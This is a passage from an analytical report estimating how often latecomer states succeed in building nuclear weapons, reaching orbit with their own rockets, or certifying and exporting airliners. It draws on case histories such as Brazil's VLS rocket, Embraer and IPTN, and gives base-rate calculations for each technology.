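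The argument works for Syria, where Israel also avoided retaliation by not claiming credit, which let Assad stay quiet. It is much weaker for Iraq, because Hymans dates the start of Iraq's weapons project to 1982, the year after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor. Iran's outcome remains open. That leaves one clear success, which is weak support for a general rule. 38 North also concedes that nearly all of South Korea lies within range of the North's artillery and short-range missiles, so an attack would have done far more harm to Seoul than the Osirak strike did to Israel.

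### Political interference and the Chinese exception

Hymans's own explanation is about management and uses two terms from the sociologist Max Weber. In a "legal-rational" state, institutions make it hard for politicians to meddle in technical decisions, so scientists control their own work. A "neopatrimonial" state runs on the personal power of its ruler, and officials expect him to interfere. The more such a ruler wants a bomb, the more he intervenes. He promotes loyal people over competent ones and makes technical choices for political reasons, and the scientists lose both control of the work and their commitment to it. In Hymans's account, the success rate fell because most states that tried before 1970 were developed countries with strong institutions, while most later ones were developing countries without them.

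China seems to be a counterexample. Mao Zedong ruled much as Hymans describes, yet China tested a bomb in 1964, three years ahead of its original target. Hymans credits the success to General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and valued expertise over political reliability. "As a manager, I am a servant," Nie liked to say. He protected his scientists from the political campaigns that disrupted the rest of Chinese life.

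Timing also mattered. In 1966 Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, a decade of political upheaval in which leading weapons scientists ended up working on pig farms. It badly disrupted the nuclear submarine project, which had not produced a bomb by then. Hymans argues that if Nie had been merely competent and finished on schedule, in 1967, China would probably not have had a bomb by the end of that decade either.

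States whose programmes ended without a bomb were on average richer than those that built one. Hymans compares average income per head when each programme began, in 1990 dollars adjusted for differences in prices. It was $5,520 for the states that did not build a bomb and $3,773 for those that did. The comparison is rough, because the unsuccessful programmes mostly began later, when the world was richer, and include oil-rich Libya's. Income per head is also a poor measure of what a government can spend. China was very poor in 1955 but could still concentrate a great deal of labour and talent on one project. Still, the figures show that a low average income has not prevented success.

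The objections to Hymans are serious. Gaurav Kampani, a third reviewer in McAllister and colleagues, points out that Saddam largely left his scientists alone between 1981 and 1987, yet they made little progress. He blames the chief scientist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, who insisted on an unproven component for the electromagnetic method and kept his teams from sharing information. He also blames Iraq's shortage of skilled workers and its weak industry. Mao interfered more than Saddam did, yet China built a bomb. The same Iraqi state also produced ballistic missiles and chemical weapons.

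Hymans replied that institutions create strong tendencies but "are not destiny", and that an exceptional manager such as Nie can overcome them. He accepted Kampani's summary that neopatrimonial rule is necessary for failure but not sufficient. These qualifications make the theory more plausible but less useful for forecasting, because a government in such a state cannot know in advance whether its manager will turn out like Nie or like Kamel.

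Hymans uses an index of government capacity, which he calls very crude, as a stand-in for institutional quality, and it allows a rough test. Fuhrmann lists ten low-scoring states that sought a bomb. Apart from Iran, whose case is open, four succeeded (China, India, North Korea and Pakistan) and five did not. Five of the other six catch-up programmes on the main list succeeded, and the sixth, South Korea's, stopped under pressure. Low-scoring states succeeded less often, as Hymans predicts, but on Fisher's test a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 17% of the time. Fuhrmann regards the Soviet Union as neopatrimonial despite its score, and counting it with the low-scoring states raises the figure to 29%. Hymans thinks India had strong legal-rational institutions, and if India is instead the only state moved, to the higher-scoring group, the figure falls to 8%.

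North Korea is the hardest case for Hymans's theory. It was poor, isolated and under one family's rule, and Miller and Narang (2018), in *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds*, observe that most academic theories gave it little chance of building a bomb. Its success is consistent with Hymans's view that such states take much longer, but it doesn't support the theory, because failure would have been consistent with it too.

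### Pressure and controls as a general explanation

In his book *Stopping the Bomb*, Miller argues that American policy was a major reason these programmes ended. He says that after China's test in 1964 and India's in 1974, American officials feared that each new nuclear state would prompt others, and the government moved from tolerating nuclear weapons in some friendly states to opposing them everywhere. Once that policy was in place, the threat of sanctions was credible. The political scientist Elizabeth Saunders, introducing a debate on the book (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019, *Roundtable XI-9*), explains why the effect of this threat is hard to see. Leaders who fear sanctions tend to give up early or never start, and those who go ahead are the ones who care least, so a list of sanctioned programmes makes sanctions look ineffective.

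This explanation fits the fall in success since the 1970s about as well as Hymans's does. It explains the South Korean and Taiwanese cases, and it may also explain why some states never started a programme, though those cases are missing from every count. It does little to explain Yugoslavia, where the scientists left, or Iraq, where American intelligence in 1983 found no weapons programme to sanction.

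Andrew Coe, writing in Saunders and colleagues, thinks Miller gives the Soviet Union too little credit. He argues that if Washington had let its allies have the bomb, Moscow would have let its own allies have it too, and both would have lost influence over those states without gaining much advantage. Both therefore had an interest in preventing further spread. Julia Macdonald, another contributor, accepts that sanctions mattered but notes that exporters were tightening their rules at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

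The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the obvious alternative explanation, because it came into force in 1970, just when programmes' results began to worsen. Its members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. Hymans gives it limited credit for two reasons. The inspections and export bans were weak until the early 1990s, as Iraq showed by hiding a huge programme from them, but the slowdown had begun two decades earlier. The promises of states that kept the treaty also can't explain why states that broke it did so badly. The treaty probably did more to keep countries from starting programmes than to lower the success rate of those that did.

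Supply controls have a similar problem with dates. In 1978 the United States made its nuclear exports conditional on safeguards at all of a buyer's nuclear sites, but the Nuclear Suppliers Group did the same only in 1992. Particular sales were easier to stop. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) argues that the spread of the bomb depends largely on how suppliers, buyers and the states trying to stop them interact. It credits the United States and the Soviet Union with blocking one route to the bomb, and warns that the conditions that let them restrain competition between suppliers may be eroding.

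A determined state can also plan around controls. When the Soviet Union and China refused to help it build a weapon, North Korea chose a reactor that ran on natural uranium and needed no heavy water, which spared it imports that other countries could have cut off. Sanctions were no more effective, because China feared they would bring down the regime and opposed them at the UN in 1993 and 1994. Miller and Narang conclude that the case shows the limits of export controls and unilateral sanctions.

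### Hiding, sprinting and shelter

Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, bases his explanation on which of four routes a state takes. A sprinter builds a bomb as fast as it can and is too strong for others to stop. A state in sheltered pursuit works under the protection of a great power that has other reasons to tolerate the project. China's protection of North Korea is central to the explanation. A hider works in secret because it has neither strength nor protection. A hedger, such as Sweden, develops the means to build a bomb but stops short of building one.

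All six sprinters (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India) got the bomb, and so did all three sheltered states (Israel, Pakistan and North Korea). Of the ten states that hid, only South Africa succeeded. It ran its programme in the southern hemisphere, where American surveillance was poor, and concealed how much uranium it could enrich.

Part of this pattern comes from how the categories are defined. A state counts as sheltered only if its patron did not stop the programme, so a state whose patron did stop it, such as South Korea, is classed as a hider. A weak sprinter would also have looked like a hider. Switzer finds some circular reasoning in the theory and calls it a heuristic rather than a testable model. MIT reports that Narang's model sorts more than 85% of historical cases correctly, but this measures how well it identifies the strategy a state picks,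 not whether the strategy works.

The figures are still a useful warning for a government starting now. Narang thinks only major powers can sprint, and they all have the bomb already. A state without a tolerant patron has to hide. One of ten hidden programmes succeeded, so the rule of succession gives a 17% forecast of success, with an interval from under 1% to about 45%. The 17% forecast is roughly half the one for all programmes begun since 1970.

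### Would centrifuges make it easy?

Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT, has argued that hiding a weapons programme need not be so hard. A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning cylinder that pushes heavier uranium atoms outwards, leaving slightly more of the light ones that a bomb needs near the centre. Many centrifuges in series repeat the step until the uranium is rich enough. As Miller summarises the argument, a country with fairly modest technical skills could build and run centrifuges itself, with no reactor and almost no detectable signs, and most countries that developed them on their own did so unnoticed. If Kemp is right, export controls cannot do much, and many states that have never tried to build a bomb could do so.

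Hymans's likely reply to Kemp's article is clear from his book, which came out earlier. Hymans grants that keeping centrifuges spinning for months is difficult, but says that getting large numbers of people to do such work with passion and care is harder still. Libya owned centrifuge parts but left them in their crates. Iraq's centrifuge effort under Kamel had enriched no uranium by the end of the 1991 war.

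These examples do not quite refute Kemp, because Libya bought its machines and Iraq relied on foreign suppliers, whereas his claim is about states that design simple ones for themselves. Pakistan's success with centrifuges despite its poverty does not settle the matter either, because Khan had learned the technology while working in the Netherlands for Urenco, a European enrichment company. A fair test would need states with ordinary institutions and no stolen designs that set out to enrich uranium for a bomb, and there are too few of those to say much. Kemp's evidence shows that many states could build a simple centrifuge, but whether they could complete a whole weapons programme depends on how much of the difficulty is organisational.

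### The success rate without abandoned programmes

The table removes one kind of ending at a time. Each row leaves out everything that the row above it does.

| Programmes left out | Main list | Broad list | Main list, begun since 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 15 (60%) | 9 of 21 (43%) | 3 of 9 (33%) |
| Abandoned by choice | 9 of 14 (64%) | 9 of 15 (60%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Abandoned under pressure | 9 of 13 (69%) | 9 of 13 (69%) | 3 of 7 (43%) |
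| Stopped by force | 9 of 12 (75%) | 9 of 12 (75%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |

Leaving out the programmes that governments chose to abandon barely changes the main list, which loses only Brazil. That leaves nine successes in fourteen, with an interval from 35% to 87%, and the rule of succession gives 63%. The same step raises the broad list's success rate by seventeen percentage points, from 43% to 60%. Half of that list's twelve unsuccessful programmes ended because a government no longer wanted a bomb enough, so 43% is a poor guide to how hard the work is. The two lists give almost the same rate without those cases, so much of the disagreement over the success rate was about how to treat states that changed their minds.

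Later programmes still do worse when those that ended for political reasons are excluded. In the last row, all six programmes that began before 1970 succeeded, compared with three of the six that began afterwards. With so few cases, a gap that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so the exclusion weakens the evidence for a decline in the success rate but does not eliminate it.

The higher rates are too high if some of the omitted programmes would have failed. Treating the outcomes of the abandoned and bombed programmes as unknown sets limits on the error. The main list's rate stays at 60% if all of them would have failed and rises to 80% (twelve in fifteen) if all would have succeeded. The limits are 43% and 86% for the broad list. For programmes begun since 1970 they are 33% and 67%, because Iraq, Libya and Yugoslavia count as failures either way.

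## Space launch: states that tried to reach orbit with their own rocket

The speed needed to reach orbit, nearly eight kilometres a second, has not changed since the first satellite in 1957, so states trying to catch up have had a fixed target. Satellite launchers also share much of their technology with long-range missiles. According to O'Connor and Curlee's *Shaping the U.S. Space Launch Market* (2025), the rocket that launched the first American satellite was developed from an Army ballistic missile. Of the ten states that have built nuclear weapons, all but South Africa and Pakistan have also reached orbit.

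The countries that have reached orbit with their own rocket are easy to list, but accounts of those that tried and did not are scattered through national histories. The count below is therefore based on named cases.

### The countries that reached orbit

By September 2026, fourteen countries had put a satellite in orbit on their own rockets. This count excludes Russia and Ukraine, which inherited Soviet rockets, and the European Space Agency (ESA), whose members succeeded jointly. Only ten of the fourteen belong in a count of catch-up programmes.

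The count excludes the Soviet Union because it reached orbit first. It includes the United States, which was only four months behind, because a rival had already succeeded. It excludes Italy because its rocket, Vega, was an ESA project. Italy led the work and paid for most of it, but other members contributed, and Europe already had a launcher.

New Zealand and Germany reached orbit through private firms. Rocket Lab began in New Zealand in 2006 and later moved its headquarters to California. O'Connor and Curlee report that it needed twelve years to reach orbit and has received more than $700 million in investment. Isar Aerospace, a Bavarian company, reached orbit in eight years. Its first rocket flew for 30 seconds in 2025, according to ESA's *Isar Aerospace achieves first launch to orbit from continental Europe* (2026), and its second reached orbit from Norway on 5 September 2026.

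The line between state and private programmes is blurred. In DLR's *First orbital flight of the SPECTRUM commercial launch vehicle from Germany* (2026), the head of the German space agency says Isar's rocket "was not developed under a government contract". But his agency had run a competition for small-launcher firms and bought a launch from Isar, and ESA now offers to pay up to 60% of such firms' development costs. Rocket Lab's third, fourth and fifth launches were all for American government customers. The main list excludes both cases because neither government set out to build a national rocket and paid for one.

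North Korea announced satellites in 1998 and 2009, but foreign observers judged that both launches had failed, so its first success dates from 2012. South Korea reached orbit in 2013 with a rocket that had a Russian first stage, and in 2022 with its first all-Korean one. *The HCoC and Latin America* (2022) wrongly credits Brazil with launching a satellite in 1997, on a flight that failed.

Adding Europe's joint programme to the ten national ones makes eleven successes.

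### The attempts that fell short

Four state programmes clearly qualify for the count and ended without a satellite.

Brazil's VLS rocket failed in flight in 1997 and 1999 and exploded on the ground in 2003. South Africa developed a launcher with Israeli help and tested it without a satellite in 1989 and 1990, then cancelled it in 1994 under American pressure. Iraq tested a launcher called Al-Abid in December 1989, with a working first stage and dummy upper stages. It exploded after 45 seconds, and the 1991 war ended the project. Spain worked on a small rocket called Capricornio in the 1990s and gave it up before the first test, planned for 1999 or 2000.

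Three other cases are doubtful. Argentina's Condor was mainly a missile, though its builders also had a satellite launcher in mind, and the government scrapped it in 1993. Egypt pursued a satellite launcher as part of its missile work. In the 1960s, Canada and the United States jointly funded a project to fire satellites into orbit from a very large gun, but it never tested the rocket stages needed to reach orbit.

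Indonesia has flown small research rockets and announced a satellite launcher but has not yet attempted an orbital launch. Turkey and Taiwan are also working on launchers, and all three cases are still open.

Brazil and Argentina also have programmes with no outcome yet, because both are now developing new rockets. Brazil stays on the list as a failure for its old rocket. Treating it as open would remove the best-documented failure merely because the government is trying again.

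| Programme | First attempt at orbit | First success | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1957 | 1958 | Reached orbit |
| France | 1965 | 1965 | Reached orbit |
| Japan | 1966 | 1970 | Reached orbit |
| China | 1970 | 1970 | Reached orbit |
| Britain | 1970 | 1971 | Reached orbit |
| Europe (joint) | 1968 | 1979 | Reached orbit |
| India | 1979 | 1980 | Reached orbit |
| Israel | 1988 | 1988 | Reached orbit |
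| Iran | 2008 | 2009 | Reached orbit |
| North Korea | 1998 | 2012 | Reached orbit |
| South Korea | 2009 | 2013 | Reached orbit |
| Brazil | 1997 | – | Failed |
| Iraq | – | – | Stopped by force |
| South Africa | – | – | Abandoned under pressure |
| Spain | – | – | Abandoned by choice |

### The rate

Eleven of the fifteen finished programmes reached orbit with their own rocket, a success rate of 73%, with an interval from 45% to 92%. The rule of succession gives a new programme a 71% chance of success. On the main nuclear list, nine of fifteen programmes succeeded. If the two technologies were equally hard, a gap at least this large in favour of rockets would still arise by chance about 35% of the time, so the record does not show that reaching orbit is easier.

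| How the attempts are counted | Successes / attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Main list | 11 / 15 | 73% |
| United States left out | 10 / 14 | 71% |
| Brazil treated as open | 11 / 14 | 79% |
| Europe's failed Europa rocket counted separately | 11 / 16 | 69% |
| Argentina, Egypt and Canada added as failures | 11 / 18 | 61% |
| Germany, Italy and New Zealand added as successes | 14 / 18 | 78% |
| Abandoned and forcibly stopped programmes left out | 11 / 12 | 92% |

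The figure in the last row is probably too high, since Iraq's only test ended in an explosion. Still, Brazil is the only state on the list that tried to reach orbit and never did. Nine of the eleven successful programmes reached orbit within four years of their first attempt, while Europe's took eleven years and North Korea's fourteen. Most of the programmes that did not reach orbit never made a full orbital attempt.

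### Brazil and the missile controls

Around 1980, Brazil began a programme to launch its own satellites on its own rocket from Alcântara, a Brazilian base near the equator. The air force led the work and developed the rocket from a series of research rockets. Brazilian firms were using the same technology for ballistic missiles and selling weapons to Iraq, which alarmed the US government.

In 1987 seven Western governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement to restrict exports of missile technology. According to FAS's *Fighting Proliferation*, the regime's main threshold means that members should normally refuse to transfer any missile that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Satellite launchers easily exceed that threshold.

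*Brazil's Accession to the MTCR* (Bowen, 1996) describes how the restrictions worked. Arianespace, the European launch company, had offered Brazil its Viking engine and the ability to make it, hoping to win a contract to launch two Brazilian satellites. The United States persuaded the French government to stop the transfer. A 1992 Pentagon study found that the VLS launcher was weakest in navigation and control systems, and Bowen judges that the embargo had nearly halted the project. Brazil then put a civilian agency in charge of its space programme, passed an export control law and joined the MTCR in October 1995. It was allowed to keep the launcher, and Bowen expected membership to make it possible to obtain the guidance technology it lacked.

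The first launch came two years later, nine years behind schedule according to The Space Review. It and the second launch both failed. In *VLS-1 Satellite Launch Vehicle*, IAE, the air force institute that built the rocket, blames technical problems but maintains that the control system kept both rockets on course. The institute has an interest in defending its work, but if its account is right, the embargo delayed the flights and the shortage of guidance technology did not cause the failures.

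On 22 August 2003, three days before the planned third launch of Brazil's VLS rocket, a motor ignited during routine ground tests and the explosion killed 21 engineers and technicians. The Instituto de Aeronáutica e Espaço redesigned much of the rocket and had a new launch tower ready by 2011, but the programme lacked funding. The institute told the Chamber of Deputies in 2015 that the VLS had received 15.5 million reais the year before, a fifth of the 78 million it needed. The programme ended soon afterwards without another launch. In the thesis *(Des) Governança no Programa Espacial Brasileiro*, de Castro (2024) blames poor governance and the large number of agencies involved.

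Brazil has since started two smaller rockets. Vasconcelos (2026) reports in *Mais uma tentativa* that one, a joint project with Germany, began in 2010 and stalled when the company making its motor ran into financial trouble. A group of private firms is building the other, designed to carry about 40 kilograms, with 189 million reais of public money. Its first flight is due in 2027, which outside specialists consider optimistic.

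Launcher programmes did worse after the controls began in 1987. All seven on the main list that finished before then succeeded, compared with four of the eight that finished later. A gap that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time. Including the three doubtful cases, two of which ended before 1987, raises that figure to 17%. Sorting programmes by end date also puts the slow ones in the later group, which makes the early record look better.

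The controls cannot explain every later failure either. Spain was a member of the regime when it gave up its rocket, and war ended Iraq's programme. Iran and North Korea both reached orbit under heavier sanctions than Brazil ever faced. The effect is clearer in India, where the controls delayed a more advanced rocket by years but did not stop it. India had already reached orbit when the United States imposed sanctions in 1992 over its purchase of Russian technology for engines that burn liquid hydrogen. Russia sold India some finished engine stages but withheld the know-how, and India did not fly its own version successfully until 2014.

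### Britain: success, then cancellation

Britain cancelled its long-range missile, Blue Streak, in 1960, but kept its engineers working on rockets. In 1964 the government approved Black Arrow, a small three-stage launcher based on a rocket used to test warheads. The first flight, in 1969, went out of control. The second worked but was not meant to reach orbit, and the third, in September 1970, failed because its second stage lost pressure.

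In July 1971 the British government announced that it would end the programme because buying launches on the American Scout rocket would be cheaper. The last Black Arrow was already on its way to the launch site at Woomera in Australia, and ministers allowed the team to fly it. On 28 October 1971 it put the satellite Prospero into orbit. Britain has not launched a satellite on its own rocket since.

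Britain counts as a success because it reached orbit, seven years after approving the project, although it did so only once. Giving up its own rocket made financial sense as long as an ally would sell launches. France, which had reached orbit six years earlier, concluded that it should not rely on American rockets.

### Europe: Europa, then Ariane

Europe's first joint launcher also began with Blue Streak. Britain was looking for a use for the cancelled missile, and in 1962 it agreed with five other European countries and Australia to build a rocket called Europa. Britain supplied the first stage, France the second and West Germany the third, while Italy built the test satellites. Each government managed its own part, and no single contractor was responsible for making the parts work together.

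The British stage performed well, but the complete rocket never reached orbit. Of the four attempts between 1968 and 1971, two failed because of the third stage, one because the nose cone did not come off and one because of the guidance system. Britain had meanwhile lost interest, and in 1973 the remaining governments dropped the project.

They replaced it that year with Ariane, a French proposal. France paid more than 60% of the cost, and its space agency ran the development. France had a strong reason to pay because the United States had agreed to launch Symphonie, a Franco-German communications satellite, only on condition that it did not compete commercially with the American-led satellite network. Ariane reached orbit on its first flight, on 24 December 1979.

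Largely the same countries and companies failed with Europa and then succeeded with Ariane, which suggests that Europa's management was a large part of the problem. It was probably not the only cause, since Ariane's engineers could also learn from ten years of Europa's mistakes. By the late 1980s, Ariane was winning about half the world's commercial satellite launches.

### South Korea: a borrowed first stage, then its own

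South Korea started developing its first launcher, Naro, in 2002. The United States was unwilling to share rocket technology, so South Korea bought the first stage from Russia and built a small second stage itself. On the first launch, in 2009, half of the nose cone failed to separate. On the second, in 2010, the rocket was lost about two minutes into its flight. The third launch put a satellite in orbit in January 2013.

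Russia kept the workings of its stage secret, so South Korea learned from Naro how to run a launch but not how to build a large engine. Building one was the aim of Nuri, a three-stage rocket with Korean engines throughout, which the government had started in 2010. On Nuri's first flight, in 2021, the third stage shut down too early. The second flight reached orbit in June 2022, twenty years after the start of Naro and twelve after the start of Nuri.

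Nuri has now succeeded in four of five flights. The latest, on 7 October 2026, released 14 of its 15 satellites (Nam, 2026, *Nuri rocket successfully completes 5th flight*). The state is handing the rocket over to industry. Staff of the company Hanwha Aerospace worked 18 of the 22 launch-control consoles for that flight, and the company should take over completely by the eighth (Nam, 2026, *Private sector's role increased in 5th Nuri launch*).

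### Cheap launch is a moving frontier

In June 2015 Lal, Sylak-Glassman and colleagues surveyed the space industry for the American government in *Global Trends in Space*. They classed a dramatic fall in launch costs through reusable rockets as a "wildcard" that might overturn the trends they described. Six months later the American company SpaceX landed the first stage of a Falcon 9 after an orbital launch, and in 2017 it reused one.

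O'Connor and Curlee write that sending a kilogram to low orbit often cost between $10,000 and $20,000 from 2000 to 2015. SpaceX cut that cost by a factor of four to eight. The firm took six years from its founding to reach orbit, eleven to launch three times in a year and fifteen to win half the American market. By 2023 it was carrying out nearly 85% of American launches, almost two a week, and had raised more than $9.5 billion.

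Reuse is hard for a latecomer to copy because it pays off only with frequent launches. Developing a rocket that can land is expensive, and a state that launches a few satellites a year never recovers the cost. Nor can it easily attract foreign customers to make up the missing launches, because its single-use rockets cost more. South Korea plans at least one Nuri launch a year until 2032, according to the Korean news report *누리호 5차 발사 성공…발사 성공률 80% 달성→신뢰도↑* (정, 2026). That rate is high enough to keep the rocket in service but far too low to recover the cost of developing a reusable one.

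In 2023 American rockets made more than 100 orbital launches, Chinese ones 67 and Russian ones 19. India made seven, and nobody else made more than three. O'Connor and Curlee think that Russia and ESA's members are less able than China to develop reusable rockets soon, and they expect China to catch up with the United States if American technology stops improving.

A state can reasonably be counted as near the leaders if it launches at least a third as often as the United States, the leading state, or wins a large share of commercial customers. Two of the ten latecomers have done so, Europe on commercial sales and China on launch rate. That is a success rate of 20% (interval 3% to 56%), or 25% by the rule of succession. India is a doubtful third. Lal and colleagues noted in 2015 that it sold launches more cheaply than traditional suppliers, but it launched too seldom to win much of the market.

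Only Europe has clearly stayed near the leaders for ten years, and it has since fallen behind. Its newest rocket, Ariane 6, first flew in 2024, seven years after SpaceX first reused a Falcon 9, and it discards its first stage on every flight. China overtook the United States in launches in 2018, so it cannot reach the ten-year mark until 2028.

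## Aircraft: building an airliner and selling it to the world

An airliner has to earn money for airlines for twenty years or more, whereas a rocket has done its job once it reaches orbit. Before an airliner can carry passengers, a regulator must also certify it by checking its design, test results and factory against safety rules. Many other countries rely on the judgement of two regulators, the American Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which succeeded the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA).

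Airliner technology advances slowly. Airbus's A320 entered service in 1988, and its successor with new-generation engines, the A320neo, in 2016. A latecomer can also buy engines and electronics from the leaders' suppliers, so a modern specification is weak evidence of the assembler's own ability. Foreign sales are a better test, because foreign airlines could have bought from the leaders instead.

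A programme therefore reached the capability if a regulator certified an airliner it had built, and reached the frontier if foreign airlines bought its aircraft. It stayed at the frontier if the maker was still competitive ten years later. No published dataset covers such programmes, so the count is based on named cases.

### Embraer and IPTN

Brazil founded Embraer in 1969, and Indonesia founded IPTN, later renamed Indonesian Aerospace, in 1976. Both were state companies with a large home market, and both learned partly by building small foreign aircraft under licence. Steenhuis and de Bruijn, in *High Technology in Developing Countries*, compared them with the Romanian and Chinese industries up to 2004. By then Embraer was selling jets around the world, while IPTN had sold some aircraft to foreign armed forces but had made no purely commercial sales abroad.

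In 1950 Brazil's government began a teaching and research programme for aviation, with help from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so when Embraer was founded it could recruit from nearly two decades of graduates. The government's research centre had already flown the prototype of the company's first transport, the Bandeirante, in 1968.

Indonesia opened a factory before it designed an airliner of its own. IPTN's founder, B. J. Habibie, had been a senior engineer in West Germany, and in its first year the company assembled the C-212, a Spanish 24-seat turboprop that had first flown in 1971. Its engineers learned on the job or on courses abroad. IPTN then needed about eleven years to make the whole aircraft itself. In 1989, thirteen years after opening, it announced the N-250, a turboprop for up to 68 passengers and its first fully Indonesian design.

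Embraer bought its engines abroad and American suppliers made most of the N-250's components, so imported parts do not explain the different outcomes. But Embraer got more out of its suppliers, since it looked for partners to pay a third of the development cost of its 70- to 108-seat jets and share the risk.

Certification was a clearer difference between the two companies. IPTN and the Spanish firm CASA jointly designed the CN-235, a 44-seat turboprop, and each assembled it. The Spanish-built aircraft had FAA and JAA certificates, although more than half their content came from Indonesia. The Indonesian-built ones still had neither in 1996. The United States and Indonesia had no agreement to recognise each other's certificates, and the FAA was not convinced that Indonesia's procedures were thorough or independent of IPTN. Indonesian parts were evidently good enough for certified aircraft,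 but Indonesia lacked a regulator that other countries trusted. By the end of 2002, CASA had delivered about 250 CN-235s and IPTN 47.

Price was a problem too. One Indonesian airline official refused to lease CN-235s because he could get Boeing 737s for the same money.

Both companies eventually lost their government's support. Embraer lost money for eleven years in a row and cut more than half its workforce. The government privatised it in 1994. By then its 30-seat turboprop, the EMB-120, had FAA and European certificates and had won a third of its market. Embraer was also developing a 50-seat jet, the ERJ-145, which the FAA certified in 1996, just as demand for small jets began to grow rapidly. The company returned to profit in 1998.

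That same year the International Monetary Fund, which was lending to Indonesia during the Asian financial crisis, required the government to stop supporting IPTN. The N-250 had flown in 1995 but had not been certified. IPTN dismissed a third of its 15,000 workers and looked to China for the last $90 million it needed for certification, but it never sold an N-250. The aircraft's official cost was more than $650 million, while the American government's audit office estimated the programme's total cost at $1.2 billion.

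The crisis probably finished off a programme that was already in trouble. IPTN had planned to get FAA approval by 1997, but that year the FAA refused to accept its second prototype for testing because its component documents were not in order. Embraer also had luck and help that IPTN did not. Its jet came at the right moment, and Brazil cut foreign buyers' interest rates by up to 3.5 percentage points until the World Trade Organization ruled the subsidy illegal in 1999. But Embraer could not have used that luck without the trained engineers and Western certificates it already had.

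### What a maker needs besides a factory

Steenhuis and de Bruijn conclude that an aircraft maker needs much more than the ability to build aircraft to survive. It also has to design them, support them anywhere in the world and have enough money to last through long downturns. Many authors consider a type successful if it sells 600 aircraft, and only eleven jet airliners had sold more than that by the end of 2002.

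Romania's experience shows why design skill matters. In 1978 its state factory in Bucharest, later called Romaero, bought a licence to build 82 BAC 1-11s, a British jet with about 100 seats. The jet's maker considered it to be at the end of its life. The plan was to raise Romanian content in steps until the factory made the 22nd aircraft entirely by itself in 1987. But Romania was short of foreign currency for British parts, and local suppliers could not meet the quality standards, so production kept stopping. Tighter noise rules then made new engines necessary, but the factory had no authority to change the design, and nobody would pay for the work. It had completed nine aircraft, all for Romanian customers, when the programme ended in 1992. Since 1994 Romaero has concentrated on parts for companies such as Boeing and Bombardier.

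China struggled to build airliners at a competitive cost. Its Shanghai factory assembled 35 MD-82 jets from American kits, and five of them went to buyers in the United States. A follow-on deal for the MD-90, with more than half the airframe made in China, ended in 1998 without producing any aircraft there. A Chinese-built MD-90 would have cost about $10 million more than an American-built one. The American line built about 139 of the earlier model in 1990, while the Chinese line never built more than eight in a year.

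Steenhuis and de Bruijn therefore advise poorer countries to advance in small steps instead of leaping ahead. Four cases with one success cannot establish that rule. China had never completely built a medium-sized airliner, so they also doubted that it could design one, but it has since certified two. Unlike those of Romania and Indonesia, its government had the money and the home market to keep paying for mistakes.

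### Interrupted progress

The economists Daniel Vértesy and Adam Szirmai (2010), in *Interrupted Innovation*, ask why latecomers in aerospace so often advance for years and then fall back. In their account, an aircraft industry depends on a network of firms, universities, ministries and customers that forms under particular conditions. When a financial crisis, a new government or a shift in the world market changes those conditions, the network stops working. The country can reorganise it or lose what it has learned as projects close and engineers leave. Latecomers are especially exposed to such changes because a new airliner takes about a decade to develop and few governments keep the same priorities for that long.

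Argentina is the clearest example. Its state aircraft factory in Córdoba opened in 1927 and flew a jet fighter in 1947, earlier than most countries. After a coup removed President Perón in 1955, the German designers he had recruited left, and the fighter never entered mass production. In the 1980s Argentina joined Brazil to develop the CBA-123, a 19-seat turboprop. It flew in 1990 but was too expensive to find buyers, and the two countries cancelled it before it was certified. Argentina handed the factory to the American company Lockheed Martin in 1995 and took it back in 2009.

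Japan had a much stronger industrial base but still failed to stay in the airliner business. A government-backed consortium developed the YS-11, a 60-seat turboprop that won FAA approval in 1965, and built about 180. It sold many abroad, including to Piedmont Airlines in the United States, but lost money on the programme and ended production in 1973. Japanese companies later made large parts of Boeing's airliners, but for decades none built a complete airliner of its own.

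In 2008 Mitsubishi Heavy Industries launched a regional jet, later called the SpaceJet, with government subsidies and a plan to deliver the first one in 2013. The jet first flew in 2015, after several delays. Mitsubishi then had to redesign much of the wiring and the layout of the electronics to meet safety rules, and it cancelled the project in 2023, before the jet was certified. Its engineers knew how to make aircraft parts to the highest standard but had little experience of proving to a regulator that a whole aircraft was safe. American pilots' contracts also contributed to the failure, because they limited the size of regional jets and kept the larger SpaceJet model out of its main market.

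The idea of interrupted innovation describes these histories well but is little help in predicting which industries will recover. Brazil's industry was interrupted as badly as Indonesia's in the 1990s, and a forecaster in 1993 could easily have expected Embraer to close.

Russia's Superjet shows that exports can also be temporary, since it lost its foreign airlines less than ten years after EASA approved it. Russian regulators certified the jet, which has about 100 seats, in 2011, and EASA followed in 2012. Interjet of Mexico bought about twenty, and the Irish airline CityJet flew several. Wu (2026), in a consultancy's analysis titled *Beyond Western Validation*, blames slow delivery of spare parts for much of the damage to the jet's exports. CityJet gave up its Superjets in 2019, and Interjet stopped flying in 2020. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, EASA suspended the certificate and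 the French partner stopped supporting the engines. Russia has been redesigning the aircraft with a Russian engine and parts.

### China's two jets

China's first attempt at a large airliner was the Y-10, a 150-seat jet that resembled the Boeing 707. It flew in 1980, but the government ended the programme after two prototypes because of cost and weak demand. Through the 1990s China tried and failed to agree on a joint aircraft with South Korea, Airbus, Boeing and the Dutch company Fokker.

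In 2002 China began developing its own regional jet, the ARJ21, now called the C909. China's regulator certified it in 2014. The state company Comac makes the C909 and the larger C919, which competes with the A320neo and Boeing's 737 MAX. The C919 first flew in 2017 and received its Chinese certificate in 2022.

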